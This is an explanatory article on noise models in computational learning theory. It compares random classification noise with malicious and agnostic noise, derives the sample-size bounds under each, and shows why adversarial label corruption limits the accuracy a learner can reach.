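# Random classification noise and adversarial noise in learning theory

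## Learning from labelled examples, and three ways the data can be wrong

Random classification noise (RCN) is a model of mislabelled training data in which each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, below one half. It belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies which rules a program can learn from examples, and how many examples and how much computing time it needs. The field's two other standard models of bad data are malicious noise, in which an imaginary adversary replaces whole examples, and agnostic learning, in which the labels may follow any pattern. Researchers usually regard RCN as the mildest of the three. The noise-free theory, which all three modify, helps explain why.

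### Learning when every label is right

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the set-up with a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveller thoroughly and so finds out who is smuggling. Each traveller, described by visible attributes such as hairstyle and nervousness, is an instance x. The correct answer, 1 for a smuggler and 0 otherwise, is the label. The target f is the true rule that connects attributes to labels, and the hypothesis h is the rule the official settles on. The official does not know f, but knows a family of candidate rules that contains it, called the concept class. Travellers arrive at random from a distribution D, which the official does not know either.

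Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced the standard of success for such problems. Its name is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and it has two parameters. Let the clean error of a hypothesis be the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh instance:

clean error of h = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

A learning algorithm meets the PAC criterion if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis whose clean error is at most ε. If customs will accept a rule that classifies at least 80% of travellers correctly, then ε is 0.2. If they want to be 98% sure that one training period will produce such a rule, then δ is 0.02. Neither parameter can be zero. The rule can only be approximately correct because some kinds of traveller are so rare that they may never turn up in training, and it can only probably be so because there is always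 a small chance that the training period was unrepresentative.

Valiant's model is distribution-free, so the algorithm must succeed for every possible D. This is less demanding than it sounds because the same D supplies both the training and test examples, so instances too rare to show up in training are also too rare to add much to the error.

How many examples does this take? Suppose that the class contains N rules and that the algorithm outputs any rule that fits all m training examples. A rule with clean error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N·e^(−εm). That falls to δ or lower once

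m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

Because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, many more rules require only a few more examples. Conjunctions over 20 yes-or-no attributes are rules such as "nervous, and travelling alone, and not carrying a briefcase". Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 250 examples are enough. Doubling the attributes to 40 raises the number of rules to about 12 quintillion, but the number of examples only to 470.

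The learner also needs time to find a rule that fits the examples. Trying 3.5 billion rules one by one is slow, and trying 12 quintillion is infeasible. Conjunctions have a shortcut, which is to start with every possible condition and delete each one that some positive example violates. Many other classes have no known shortcut. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives Boolean circuits as an extreme case. A modest number of examples is enough, in principle, to learn any circuit of modest size, but finding a circuit that fits those examples can be computationally hard. For an algorithm to be efficient, the number of examples and the running time must both grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε. Noise can increase either one without increasing the other.

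For classes with infinitely many rules, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln N. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces, which label points according to which side of a flat boundary they fall on, have VC dimension n + 1 in n-dimensional space. Although there are infinitely many halfspaces, a finite sample is therefore enough to learn one, and the sample size needed grows with n.

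All of this relies on correct labels. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out that a single wrong label can make the shortcut for conjunctions fail. Suppose an innocent traveller with none of the listed attributes is labelled "smuggler". The algorithm treats this as a positive example and deletes every condition that requires an attribute to be present, including those that belong in the target, and it never restores them. The general method of finding a rule that fits every example can also fail, because after one wrong label the class may contain no such rule.

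### How each model produces an example

In the noise-free theory, the source of examples draws x from D and returns the pair (x, f(x)). Each noise model changes this procedure.

Under RCN, the source draws x from D and flips its label with probability η, returning (x, 1 − f(x)) instead of (x, f(x)). Chance alone determines which labels are flipped, and the instances never change. Each label is flipped independently, so the examples are also independent. The learner sees only noisy labels but must still achieve a clean error of at most ε.

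The noise rate η must be below one half. At exactly one half, every label is a fair coin toss and carries no information about f. Above one half, as Angluin and Laird note, the labels carry information, but they match the opposite of f more often than they match f, and a learner cannot in general tell which of the two is the target. Just below one half, learning is possible but slow. The usual definition therefore gives the learner an upper bound η_b on the noise rate, with η ≤ η_b < 1/2, and lets the number of examples and the running time grow polynomially with 1/(1 − 2η_b).

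In the customs hall, RCN would mean that the official sometimes misses contraband, or arrests an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in the luggage, and that these errors happen at the same rate whoever is being searched. Angluin and Laird acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They think the model suits a setting where one reliable process selects the examples and a separate, error-prone process labels them. It does not suit a setting where a bad telephone line garbles the description of the traveller as well as the verdict.

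Malicious noise includes that kind of garbling and much worse. The source first tosses the coin. On tails, it draws x from D and returns the correct pair (x, f(x)). On heads, an adversary supplies any pair (x′, b), choosing the instance and label that will do the most harm. The adversary controls everything about these examples except when they occur. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. The adversary also knows how the earlier examples came out but not which instances will come next, a restriction also described in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Because each replacement may depend on earlier examples, the examples are no longer independent. The learner must still reach a clean error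 of at most ε on instances from D, even though part of the training sample may not have come from D.

Kearns and Li defend planning for adversarial noise on grounds of consistency. Valiant's theory assumes nothing about the distribution of instances, because a learner rarely knows it. It would be odd to be that cautious about the good data and then assume that the bad data are well behaved, when a hardware fault, for example, can corrupt a record in ways nobody would predict.

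Agnostic learning drops the coin, and it drops the target as well. There is a fixed distribution P over pairs (x, y) of an instance and a label, and the source draws one pair from it. Nothing requires y to be a function of x, so the same instance can arrive with label 1 on one occasion and label 0 on another. Since there may be no f to compare with, the definition uses the noisy error, the probability that a hypothesis disagrees with the label the learner is shown:

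noisy error of h = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

OPT is the lowest noisy error of any rule in the class. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis has noisy error at most OPT + ε. The hypothesis therefore has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule has a high error.

In agnostic learning, it is less obvious who decides which examples are wrong. Servedio suggests thinking of P as the work of an adversary who corrupts the labels of a fraction OPT of the examples. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) classes agnostic learning as the case of an "oblivious" adversary, who chooses the corruption without seeing the sample. The adversary can mislabel all travellers from one city, but the number of them in the sample is random. The examples are still drawn independently, with genuine instances. RCN also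 fits this description, since it is one particular P, with OPT equal to η when the target is in the class.

Clean error and noisy error are easy to confuse, and much of the theory of label noise is about how well one predicts the other. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls the clean error "risk" and the noisy error "disagreement rate". Under RCN with η = 0.2, a learner that finds the target exactly has a clean error of zero but a noisy error of 0.2. When there is a target f and only labels are wrong, the two errors of a hypothesis h can never differ by more than the share of wrong labels, because h can disagree with f only where h disagrees with the label or the label disagrees with f. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the errors can still differ by as much as 0.2.

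### Ten points, three times over

To illustrate the differences, suppose the instances are numbers between 0 and 10, all equally likely, and the class consists of threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it is at or above some threshold and 0 otherwise. If the target's threshold is 5, a hypothesis with threshold t has clean error |t − 5|/10.

The table shows ten draws, first with correct labels and then under each model. The corruption rate is 0.2 in every model. For RCN and malicious noise, the coin lands heads on draws 5 and 8. For agnostic learning, every number from 6 up to 8 has the label 0, a choice made before the first draw. Bold marks the examples that differ from the clean ones.

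| Draw | Clean | RCN | Malicious noise | Agnostic learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2, label 1 | 7.2, label 1 | 7.2, label 1 | **7.2, label 0** |
| 2 | 1.4, label 0 | 1.4, label 0 | 1.4, label 0 | 1.4, label 0 |
| 3 | 5.6, label 1 | 5.6, label 1 | 5.6, label 1 | 5.6, label 1 |
| 4 | 3.1, label 0 | 3.1, label 0 | 3.1, label 0 | 3.1, label 0 |
| 5 | 9.0, label 1 | **9.0, label 0** | **6.1, label 0** | 9.0, label 1 |
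| 6 | 4.5, label 0 | 4.5, label 0 | 4.5, label 0 | 4.5, label 0 |
| 7 | 6.3, label 1 | 6.3, label 1 | 6.3, label 1 | **6.3, label 0** |
| 8 | 2.2, label 0 | **2.2, label 1** | **6.2, label 0** | 2.2, label 0 |
| 9 | 8.1, label 1 | 8.1, label 1 | 8.1, label 1 | 8.1, label 1 |
| 10 | 0.7, label 0 | 0.7, label 0 | 0.7, label 0 | 0.7, label 0 |

No threshold fits all ten labels in any of the three noisy columns. A natural fallback, which Angluin and Laird studied, is to pick the rule that contradicts the fewest labels.

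Choosing the threshold that contradicts the fewest labels works in the RCN column. Any threshold above 4.5 and up to 5.6 contradicts only the two flipped labels and has a clean error of at most 0.06. Every other threshold contradicts at least three labels. The flipped labels are at 9.0 and 2.2, far from the boundary and on opposite sides of it, so together they do not favor any other threshold.

The adversary in the next column had the same two opportunities and used them more effectively. The coin removed the honest examples at 9.0 and 2.2, and the adversary replaced them with two fake examples just above 5.6, both labelled 0. The target now contradicts two labels, but a threshold between 6.2 and 6.3 contradicts only one, that of the honest example at 5.6. The learner therefore picks the wrong rule, with a clean error between 0.12 and 0.13.

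In the agnostic column, the best threshold on the sample lies between 7.2 and 8.1 and disagrees with one label. Over the whole distribution the best threshold is 8, which disagrees with the labels only between 5 and 6, so OPT is 0.1. The original target at 5 has a noisy error of 0.2. A learner that outputs 8 is therefore optimal by the agnostic standard, but its clean error, measured against the original target, is 0.3. This exceeds its noisy error by 0.2, the full share of wrong labels, and more data would not move the learner back towards 5.

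The RCN result here was partly luck. If the coin had landed heads only on draws 3 and 7, the examples at 5.6 and 6.3 would both have carried the label 0, and all ten labels would have fitted a threshold between 6.3 and 7.2. The chance of exactly that outcome is 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.7%. With a thousand draws, the same mishap would be far less likely, because the coin would have to flip the labels of a long run of neighbouring points and leave most of the others alone. The agnostic pattern does not depend on luck, because it mislabels every number from 6 up to 8, however many are drawn.

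### Where the models came from, and the word "benign"

The malicious error model is the most hostile of the three and the oldest. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) allowed malicious errors a year after the PAC model appeared. Its algorithms coped with a low rate of such errors, and Valiant raised the possibility that learning might be feasible only when errors are rare. Kearns and Li later supported this formally, at least for malicious errors in the distribution-free setting.

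Angluin and Laird responded by removing the adversary but keeping the coin flip that decides which labels are wrong. They found that learning remains possible even when these more predictable errors affect nearly half of the labels.

Agnostic learning came out of a different worry, that real data may not follow any simple rule. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) took their general framework from work David Haussler published in 1992 on how many examples such learning needs, and studied how much computation it needs. They coined the name "agnostic" because the designer of the algorithm may know nothing about the target beforehand. Their agnostic PAC model is slightly narrower than the definition above. It still assumes a target function, though this can be any function, so the same instance always gets the same label.

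The terms used to describe RCN settled early. Kearns and Li called it "more benign" than their own model, and Kearns (1998) credited Angluin and Laird with formalising "the simplest type of white label noise". Servedio's survey uses both words, describing RCN as "relatively benign" and as non-adversarial "white noise" that affects only labels. In signal processing, white noise is a disturbance with no pattern, like the hiss of an untuned radio. The term suits RCN because an observer who knows an instance, its correct label and every other flip in the sample is no better able to predict whether that instance's label was flipped. Other models relax this condition. Under Massart noise, for example, the chance of a flip may vary with the instance.

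Calling random classification noise "benign" is a claim about its effect on learning. Servedio reasons that high rates of noise should be tolerable, "at least sometimes", when no adversary is behind it, and the results mostly support this. Angluin and Laird's algorithm learns conjunctions efficiently at any random noise rate below one half, whereas no algorithm can succeed once the rate of malicious noise is much above the target error ε. A learner aiming for 99% accuracy can therefore tolerate 40% random flips but not 3% malicious errors. Servedio's qualification is needed because, for some classes that are easy to learn from clean data, nobody has found an efficient algorithm that tolerates random flips.

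## Why independent flips keep the rules in order, and what they cost in data

Under random classification noise, an equation relates the noisy error, which the learner can estimate by counting disagreements with the noisy labels, to the clean error, which it must keep small. The equation shows why learning is still possible despite random flips and why it needs more data.

### From clean error to noisy error

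Take any hypothesis h with clean error e and draw one noisy example. The hypothesis contradicts the label if h is wrong about the instance and the coin left the label alone, or if h is right and the coin flipped the label. (If h is wrong and the coin also flipped the label, the two mistakes cancel and h agrees with the label.) The coin lands the same way whether or not h is right, so the probabilities multiply, and the total is

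noisy error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η) × e.

For a fixed noise rate η, this is a straight line that starts at η, the noisy error of the target itself, and rises with slope 1 − 2η.

| Clean error | Noisy error at η = 0.2 | Noisy error at η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.450 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.455 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.460 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The slope is positive whenever η is below one half, so a hypothesis with a lower clean error also has a lower noisy error. Random flips raise the error of every hypothesis that beats guessing, and they shrink the differences between hypotheses. A difference of 0.05 in clean error becomes 0.03 in noisy error at η = 0.2 and 0.005 at η = 0.45. At one half the slope is zero, so all hypotheses have the same noisy error, and above one half the ranking reverses.

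The derivation requires no assumptions about the distribution of instances or the class of rules. In particular, as Diochnos stresses, the class need not contain a perfect rule. If the best rule has a clean error of 0.10, then at η = 0.2 its noisy error is 0.26, and every worse rule has a higher noisy error. Conversely, the rule with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error.

In the threshold example with agnostic labels, the threshold at 8 has a noisy error of 0.1, which is lower than the target's 0.2 at 5. If the same share of labels had been flipped at random, the target's noisy error would still have been 0.2, but the noisy error of the threshold at 8 would have been 0.38.

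The rules stay in order because the flip rate is the same where h is right as where h is wrong. If the rate depends on the instance, the order can change. Angluin and Laird give an example with two instances. One is drawn 90% of the time and has a flip rate of 0.48, and the other is drawn 10% of the time and has a flip rate of 0.6. The target has a noisy error of 0.492, while a rule that is wrong only about the rarer instance has a noisy error of 0.472.

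Under RCN, the learner can therefore treat the labels as if they were all correct and choose the rule that contradicts the fewest of them. The learner does not need to know η, or even that the data are noisy. *Label Noise* (2024) extends this to noise that depends on the instance and to problems with more than two labels. It proves that ignoring the noise and minimising disagreements is nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee.

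### How many examples are enough

The equation describes averages over the whole distribution. On a small sample, an unlucky set of flips can still make a bad rule fit the noisy labels better than the target does, as it could with ten draws in the threshold example. Angluin and Laird worked out how large a sample makes this unlikely for a finite class of rules. George Shackelford and Dennis Volper discovered the same theorem independently.

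Suppose the customs official has a checklist of 19 warning signs, and the correct verdict depends only on how many of them a traveller shows. A rule assigns a verdict to each of the 20 possible counts, from 0 to 19, so the class H contains 2^20 rules, about a million. Diochnos uses such rules, known as symmetric Boolean functions, as a case where minimising disagreements is easy. The official groups the travellers by count and adopts the majority label in each group. For many other classes, including conjunctions, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally hard, but this difficulty is separate from how many examples are needed.

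The learner must avoid bad rules, meaning those with a clean error of ε or more. The target has a noisy error of exactly η, and a bad rule has one of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The proof starts from this gap of at least ε(1 − 2η).

Suppose the sample is representative, meaning that each rule's observed rate of disagreement differs from its noisy error by less than half the gap. Then the target's observed rate is below the midpoint of the gap and every bad rule's is above it, so the rule with the fewest disagreements cannot be bad. It may not be the target, but its clean error is below ε.

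How likely is a representative sample? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent observations strays from its expected value. For m observations that are each 0 or 1, the chance of a deviation of ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2mξ²). Here each observation records whether a given rule contradicts a given label, and ξ is half the gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2. For any single rule, the chance that the sample misleads by this much is therefore at most

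2e^(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2).

The learner needs every rule's rate to be accurate at once. The union bound covers this: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. With |H| rules, the chance of an unrepresentative sample is at most |H| times the expression above. It falls to δ or lower once

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

A learner that knows only an upper bound η_b on η can use η_b instead. This can only increase m, so the guarantee still holds. The argument also covers a class with no perfect rule, in which case the winning rule has a clean error within ε of the best in the class.

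For the official's million rules, with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 39,000 examples at η = 0.2 and about 1.4 million at η = 0.45. The noise-free bound for the same class is 338. Most of the jump from 338 to 39,000 comes from the method of proof. Even with η set to zero, the new formula gives about 14,000, although 338 examples are enough. The noise itself contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 100 at η = 0.45.

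### Removing a factor of 1/ε

The proof is wasteful because it estimates the noisy error of every rule accurately, when all that matters is whether a bad rule beats the target. Where a bad rule and the target agree, a label counts for both or against both, so only the instances where they disagree can separate them.

Suppose that k of the examples are contested between the target and some bad rule. The bad rule ties or wins only if the coin flipped at least half of those k labels. On average the coin flips a share η of them, so Hoeffding's inequality, applied in one direction only, puts the chance of this at no more than e^(−k(1 − 2η)²/2). A bad rule disagrees with the target on at least a share ε of all instances, so about εm or more of the m examples are contested. Allowing for the randomness of k and adding up over all the rules gives

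m ≥ 2 ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²).

This grows as 1/ε where the earlier bound grew as 1/ε². For the official's class, again with ε = δ = 0.05, the two bounds are roughly:

| Noise rate η | Bound with 1/ε² | Bound with 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 670 |
| 0.2 | 39,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.4 | 350,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.45 | 1.4 million | 67,000 |

In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Philip Laird obtained a bound that grows as 1/ε, along with a lower bound. Without noise, an infinite class can be learned from a finite sample if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, and Laird showed that the same holds under RCN. With unlimited computing time, random flips therefore never make a learnable class unlearnable.

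Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, generalised Laird's bound to any class of finite VC dimension. They proved that minimising disagreements succeeds with a number of examples of order

d / (ε(1 − 2η)²),

up to logarithmic factors. They also showed, from a lower bound by Hans Ulrich Simon, that nobody can improve this significantly.

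Growth as 1/ε is slower than agnostic learning generally allows. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) showed that when even the best rule has a non-zero error, the number of examples must in general grow as 1/ε², and under RCN the best rule has a noisy error of η. RCN avoids this faster growth because of how labels are distributed on the instances where rules disagree. In the general agnostic case, the labels on half of all instances might be 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 with probability 0.49. A rule that answers 0 there has a noisy error only 0.01 higher than a rule that answers 1, but to tell them apart the learner must detect a bias as small as that of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 examples are enough for 95% confidence.

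Under RCN with η = 0.2, a rule whose noisy error is 0.01 above the target's disagrees with the target on 1.7% of instances. On those instances the labels match the target four times as often as they match the rule, so the same inequality requires only 17 labels from them, or about 1,000 examples in total. Under RCN, there are no large regions where the labels are almost evenly split unless η itself is close to one half. This reduction requires the target to be in the class. If it is not, two imperfect rules can each be right on nearly half of the instances where they differ, and the slower 1/ε² rate can return even without noise.

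A computationally efficient algorithm may not achieve the 1/ε rate either. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues studied halfspaces under RCN when every instance lies at least γ from the boundary. About 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough in principle to learn such a halfspace, but their efficient algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²). Their lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms are evidence that the gap is inherent.

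### Why the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² cannot be avoided

Every bound so far contains (1 − 2η)² in the denominator, and the simplest learning problem shows that no algorithm can avoid it. In this problem, the class contains only two rules, which disagree on a share ε of the instances, and the learner must decide which one is the target. Examples on which the rules agree don't help. On each example where they disagree, the label matches the target with probability 1 − η and the other rule with probability η. These examples are all equally reliable, so the only useful information is how many labels match each rule, and no method can do better than a majority vote.

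The vote is reliable only if the target's expected lead is large compared with the random variation in the count. With k contested labels, the expected lead is k(1 − 2η) and the random variation grows as the square root of k, so the lead exceeds the variation once k reaches about 1/(1 − 2η)². Because only a fraction ε of examples are contested, the learner needs about 1/ε times as many examples in total.

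With 100 contested labels and η = 0.2, random noise flips about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 4. It would take 50 flips for the wrong rule to tie with the right one, which is more than seven standard deviations above the mean. At η = 0.45, the noise flips about 45 of the 100, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the wrong rule ties or wins about 18% of the time. At that noise rate, the learner needs about 5,600 contested labels to be as safe as it was with 100 at η = 0.2.

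Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur proved a general lower bound of this kind, of order ln(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²). It depends on the required confidence but not on the richness of the class. Simon's *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts* gives a lower bound that involves the VC dimension. A probabilistic concept gives each instance its own probability of carrying the label 1. A target under RCN is a special case, with only two probabilities, η and 1 − η. Simon's bound has order d′/(εγ²), where γ measures how far the probabilities are from one half and d′ is a version of the VC dimension that takes γ into account. For RCN, γ is proportional to 1 − 2η, so the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² appears again.

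Information theory also explains why noisy labels require more data. A correct yes-or-no label can carry up to one bit of information about the target. After random flips at rate η = 0.2 it can carry at most 0.28 bits, and at η = 0.45 at most 0.007. As η approaches one half, this maximum shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2η)². Gentile and Helmbold (1998) built their proofs in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* on this idea. They divided the number of bits a learner needs to single out the target by the number that one noisy example can supply.

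They also found that, for some natural classes, noise increases the number of examples needed by more than the simpler arguments show. Under a fixed, non-zero noise rate, the number grows as (d/ε) log(1/ε), whereas without noise it grows only as d/ε. Their example is the class of rules that assign the label 1 to a union of intervals on a line, but the result also covers halfspaces and axis-parallel rectangles. They cut the line into equal stretches and divide each stretch into 1/(4ε) equal pieces. In each stretch, the target assigns the label 1 to one piece and 0 to the rest. The learner knows this structure and only has to find the piece labelled 1 in each stretch.

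If ε = 0.01, each stretch has 25 pieces and the target assigns the label 1 to 4% of the line. Without noise, a label of 1 is rare, but a single one identifies the correct piece of its stretch. At η = 0.2, about 22% of the labels are 1, and only one in seven of those is genuine. The learner then needs enough examples for the correct piece to collect visibly more 1s than each of the other 24. A finer division creates more wrong pieces that might collect the most 1s by chance, which produces the extra logarithm.

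Noise increases the data needed by at most this extra factor, at least when η is bounded away from zero and the learner knows the distribution of instances. Such a learner can replace the class with a finite set of rules such that every rule in the class is close to one in the set. Gentile and Helmbold point out that applying Laird's analysis to this set gives a matching upper bound.

### Finding an upper bound on the noise rate

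The amount of data a learner needs depends on η, so the learner is usually given an upper bound, η_b. In the customs hall, someone would have to tell the official that, say, at most 5% of inspections give the wrong answer. Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can instead find a bound from the noisy examples alone.

By the equation for noisy error, the target's noisy error is exactly η and no rule has a lower one, so the lowest rate of disagreement on a large sample is an estimate of η. Choosing the sample size is difficult because a useful upper bound on η must fall between η and one half, and the learner does not know how narrow that gap is. A rough estimate is enough if η is 0.2, but if η is 0.49, the estimate must be accurate to within less than 0.01.

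Their procedure therefore tries a series of guesses, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to one half. In each round the learner draws a new sample, large enough to estimate the noisy error of every rule to within half the distance between the guess and one half. It then finds the lowest observed rate of disagreement. If this is below the guess by more than the margin of error, the learner stops and adopts the guess as η_b. Otherwise it moves on to the next guess. For the official's 2^20 rules, with δ = 0.05, the first five rounds use these values:

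| Round | Guess | Margin of error | Stop if the lowest rate is below | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 584 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 0.313 | 2,425 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 1/32 | 0.406 | 10,052 |
| 4 | 15/32 | 1/64 | 0.453 | 41,625 |
| 5 | 31/64 | 1/128 | 0.477 | 172,176 |

If η is 0.2, the lowest rate in round 1 will usually be near 0.2, which is too high for the learner to stop. In round 2, a rate near 0.2 is well below 0.313, so the learner stops with η_b = 3/8 after about 3,000 examples.

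As long as the estimates stay within their margins, the learner cannot stop at a guess below η. No rule's observed rate can fall below η minus the margin, so if the guess is below η, every observed rate is above the guess minus the margin. The procedure also ends quickly, because the target's observed rate is at most η plus the margin, and this is low enough to stop once the guess exceeds η by at least two margins. That happens by round 2 when η = 0.2 and by round 5 when η = 0.45. In general the number of rounds is at most 1 + log₂(1/(1 − 2η)), with the logarithm rounded up.

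The learner cannot divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the rounds, because the number of rounds is not known in advance. Instead it allows δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third and so on, so the total stays below δ however many rounds there are. The procedure could in principle run forever, but the probability of that is zero.

Diochnos adds a guarantee that when the estimates stay within their margins, the distance from η_b to one half is at least a quarter of the distance from η to one half. The sample-size formula divides by the square of this distance, so using η_b in place of η makes the sample at most 16 times larger. At η = 0.2, with η_b = 3/8, the bound with 1/ε² rises from 39,000 examples to about 225,000. Finding η_b takes 3,000 examples, far fewer than the roughly 186,000 added by its imprecision.

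A learner can reduce the number of examples needed by estimating η more closely once the procedure has stopped. By the same Hoeffding argument, about 22,000 more examples bring the lowest rate within 0.02 of η, which gives a bound of at most 0.24. With that bound, the formula gives a sample size of about 52,000.

### Why the target has to be in the class

Estimating η from the lowest noisy error requires the class to contain a perfect rule, although finding the rule with that error does not. If the best rule in the class has clean error e, its noisy error is η + (1 − 2η)e, which combines the label noise with the rule's own error. A lowest noisy error of 0.26 could mean a perfect rule and 26% noise, a rule with a clean error of 0.1 and 20% noise, or a rule with a clean error of 0.2 and 10% noise. More data would make the estimate of 0.26 more precise but would not distinguish between these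 cases.

Angluin and Laird's procedure still avoids stopping too early in this situation, because no rule can have a noisy error below η, whether or not the target is in the class. But the argument that it stops soon, with a bound reasonably close to η, no longer holds, since it relied on some rule having a noisy error of exactly η. With a poor class, the bound may be far too high. If the best rule is no better than a coin toss, every rule has a noisy error of at least one half, and the procedure will probably never stop.

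Blanchard and colleagues face the same ambiguity in a more general setting, where the two labels can have different noise rates and the learner has no fixed class of rules. Without further assumptions, even unlimited noisy data do not determine the noise rates. They replace the assumption that the target is in the class with two conditions. First, the two noise rates, defined as the share of wrong labels among the examples carrying each label, must add up to less than one. Second, the instances that truly belong to either label must not be describable as a mixture of those that belong to the other label and something else. For instance, some kinds of traveller must be almost exclusively innocent, and others almost exclusively smugglers.

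Some learning algorithms need a close estimate of η to correct the averages they compute from noisy data. The learner can avoid estimating η directly by running the algorithm once for each of a series of guessed noise rates, testing all the resulting hypotheses on fresh noisy examples, and keeping the one with the fewest disagreements. Because random flips preserve the ranking, this hypothesis is likely to be one of the best in clean error too. The repeated runs add computing time. In an early version of the method, by Michael Kearns, the number of runs grew as 1/(1 − 2η_b)². *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (Aslam, 1995) reduced this to the logarithm of 1/(1 − 2η_b).

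## Why adversarial errors limit accuracy however much data there is

Random flips increase the amount of data a learner needs but do not limit its accuracy. Under malicious or agnostic noise, the learner cannot reduce its clean error below a certain level, however much data it has. This is because an adversary who controls a small share of the examples can make two different targets produce exactly the same data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* separates benign noise models from adversarial ones by whether this limit exists.

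### Two targets that look the same

Kearns and Li turned this idea into a proof technique, the method of induced distributions. The induced distribution is the distribution of examples the learner sees after the adversary has interfered. If two targets lead to the same induced distribution, the learner cannot tell them apart, so it must fail on at least one of them if no hypothesis is accurate enough for both. Kearns and Li gave their learner separate sources of positive and negative examples, and their proof uses four instances. Diochnos reworked it for a single source, where two instances are enough.

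Suppose that every traveller in the customs hall is nervous, and that a share 1 − ε travel alone while the remaining ε have a companion. One possible target, f₁, classifies all nervous travellers as smugglers, which here means everyone. Another, f₂, classifies travellers as smugglers only if they are both nervous and alone, so accompanied travellers are not smugglers. A hypothesis that is wrong about accompanied travellers has a clean error of at least ε.

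Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary presents an accompanied traveller with the wrong label. The learner then sees three kinds of example:

| Example | Probability | With ε = 0.05 and η = 4.76% |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary traveller, "smuggler" | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 90.5% |
| Accompanied traveller, correct label | (1 − η)ε | 4.76% |
| Accompanied traveller, wrong label | η | 4.76% |

The correct and wrong labels are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives

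η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this rate, half of the accompanied travellers are labelled "smuggler" and half "innocent", whichever target is true. So a learner that picks f₁ with 95% probability when f₁ is the target also picks it with 95% probability when f₂ is. From a larger sample, the learner would only learn more surely that the two labels are equally common. If the noise rate is higher than ε/(1 + ε), the adversary can bring the effective rate back down to this value by returning honest examples on some of the heads.

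Diochnos requires a clean error strictly below ε, so a hypothesis with a clean error of exactly ε fails. The definition used so far, like Servedio's, allows a clean error of exactly ε. Under that definition, the adversary needs accompanied travellers to be slightly more common than ε, so the proof rules out learning at every noise rate above ε/(1 + ε) but not at that rate itself.

The proof requires only that the class contain two rules that agree on one instance and disagree on another, as almost every class of interest does. The choice of distribution matters more. A distribution-free learner must work even when two rules differ on only 5% of instances under D. If any two rules in the class differed on at least 30% of instances under D, the same calculation shows that the adversary would need a rate of 0.3/1.3, or 23%, to make two of them look alike.

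At a malicious noise rate of η, the lowest clean error that a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η), which is 5.3% at η = 0.05 and 25% at η = 0.2. Given enough data, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training data comes as close to this limit as desired, so the limit is exact for hypotheses that always give the same answer to the same instance.

### What changes if the hypothesis can toss a coin

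Some sources give the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 9.1% for ε = 0.05. This higher limit applies to randomised hypotheses, which may toss a fresh coin each time they classify an instance. If the official tosses a coin for every accompanied traveller, half of those verdicts are wrong whichever target is correct, so the clean error is ε/2, which is acceptable. To defeat this strategy, the adversary needs accompanied travellers to make up 2ε of the total, and replacing ε with 2ε in the earlier calculation gives the higher limit.

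The hypothesis itself has to be randomized, with a new coin toss for each prediction. A learner that tosses one coin at the end of training to choose between f₁ and f₂ still has a 50% chance of being wrong about every accompanied traveller.

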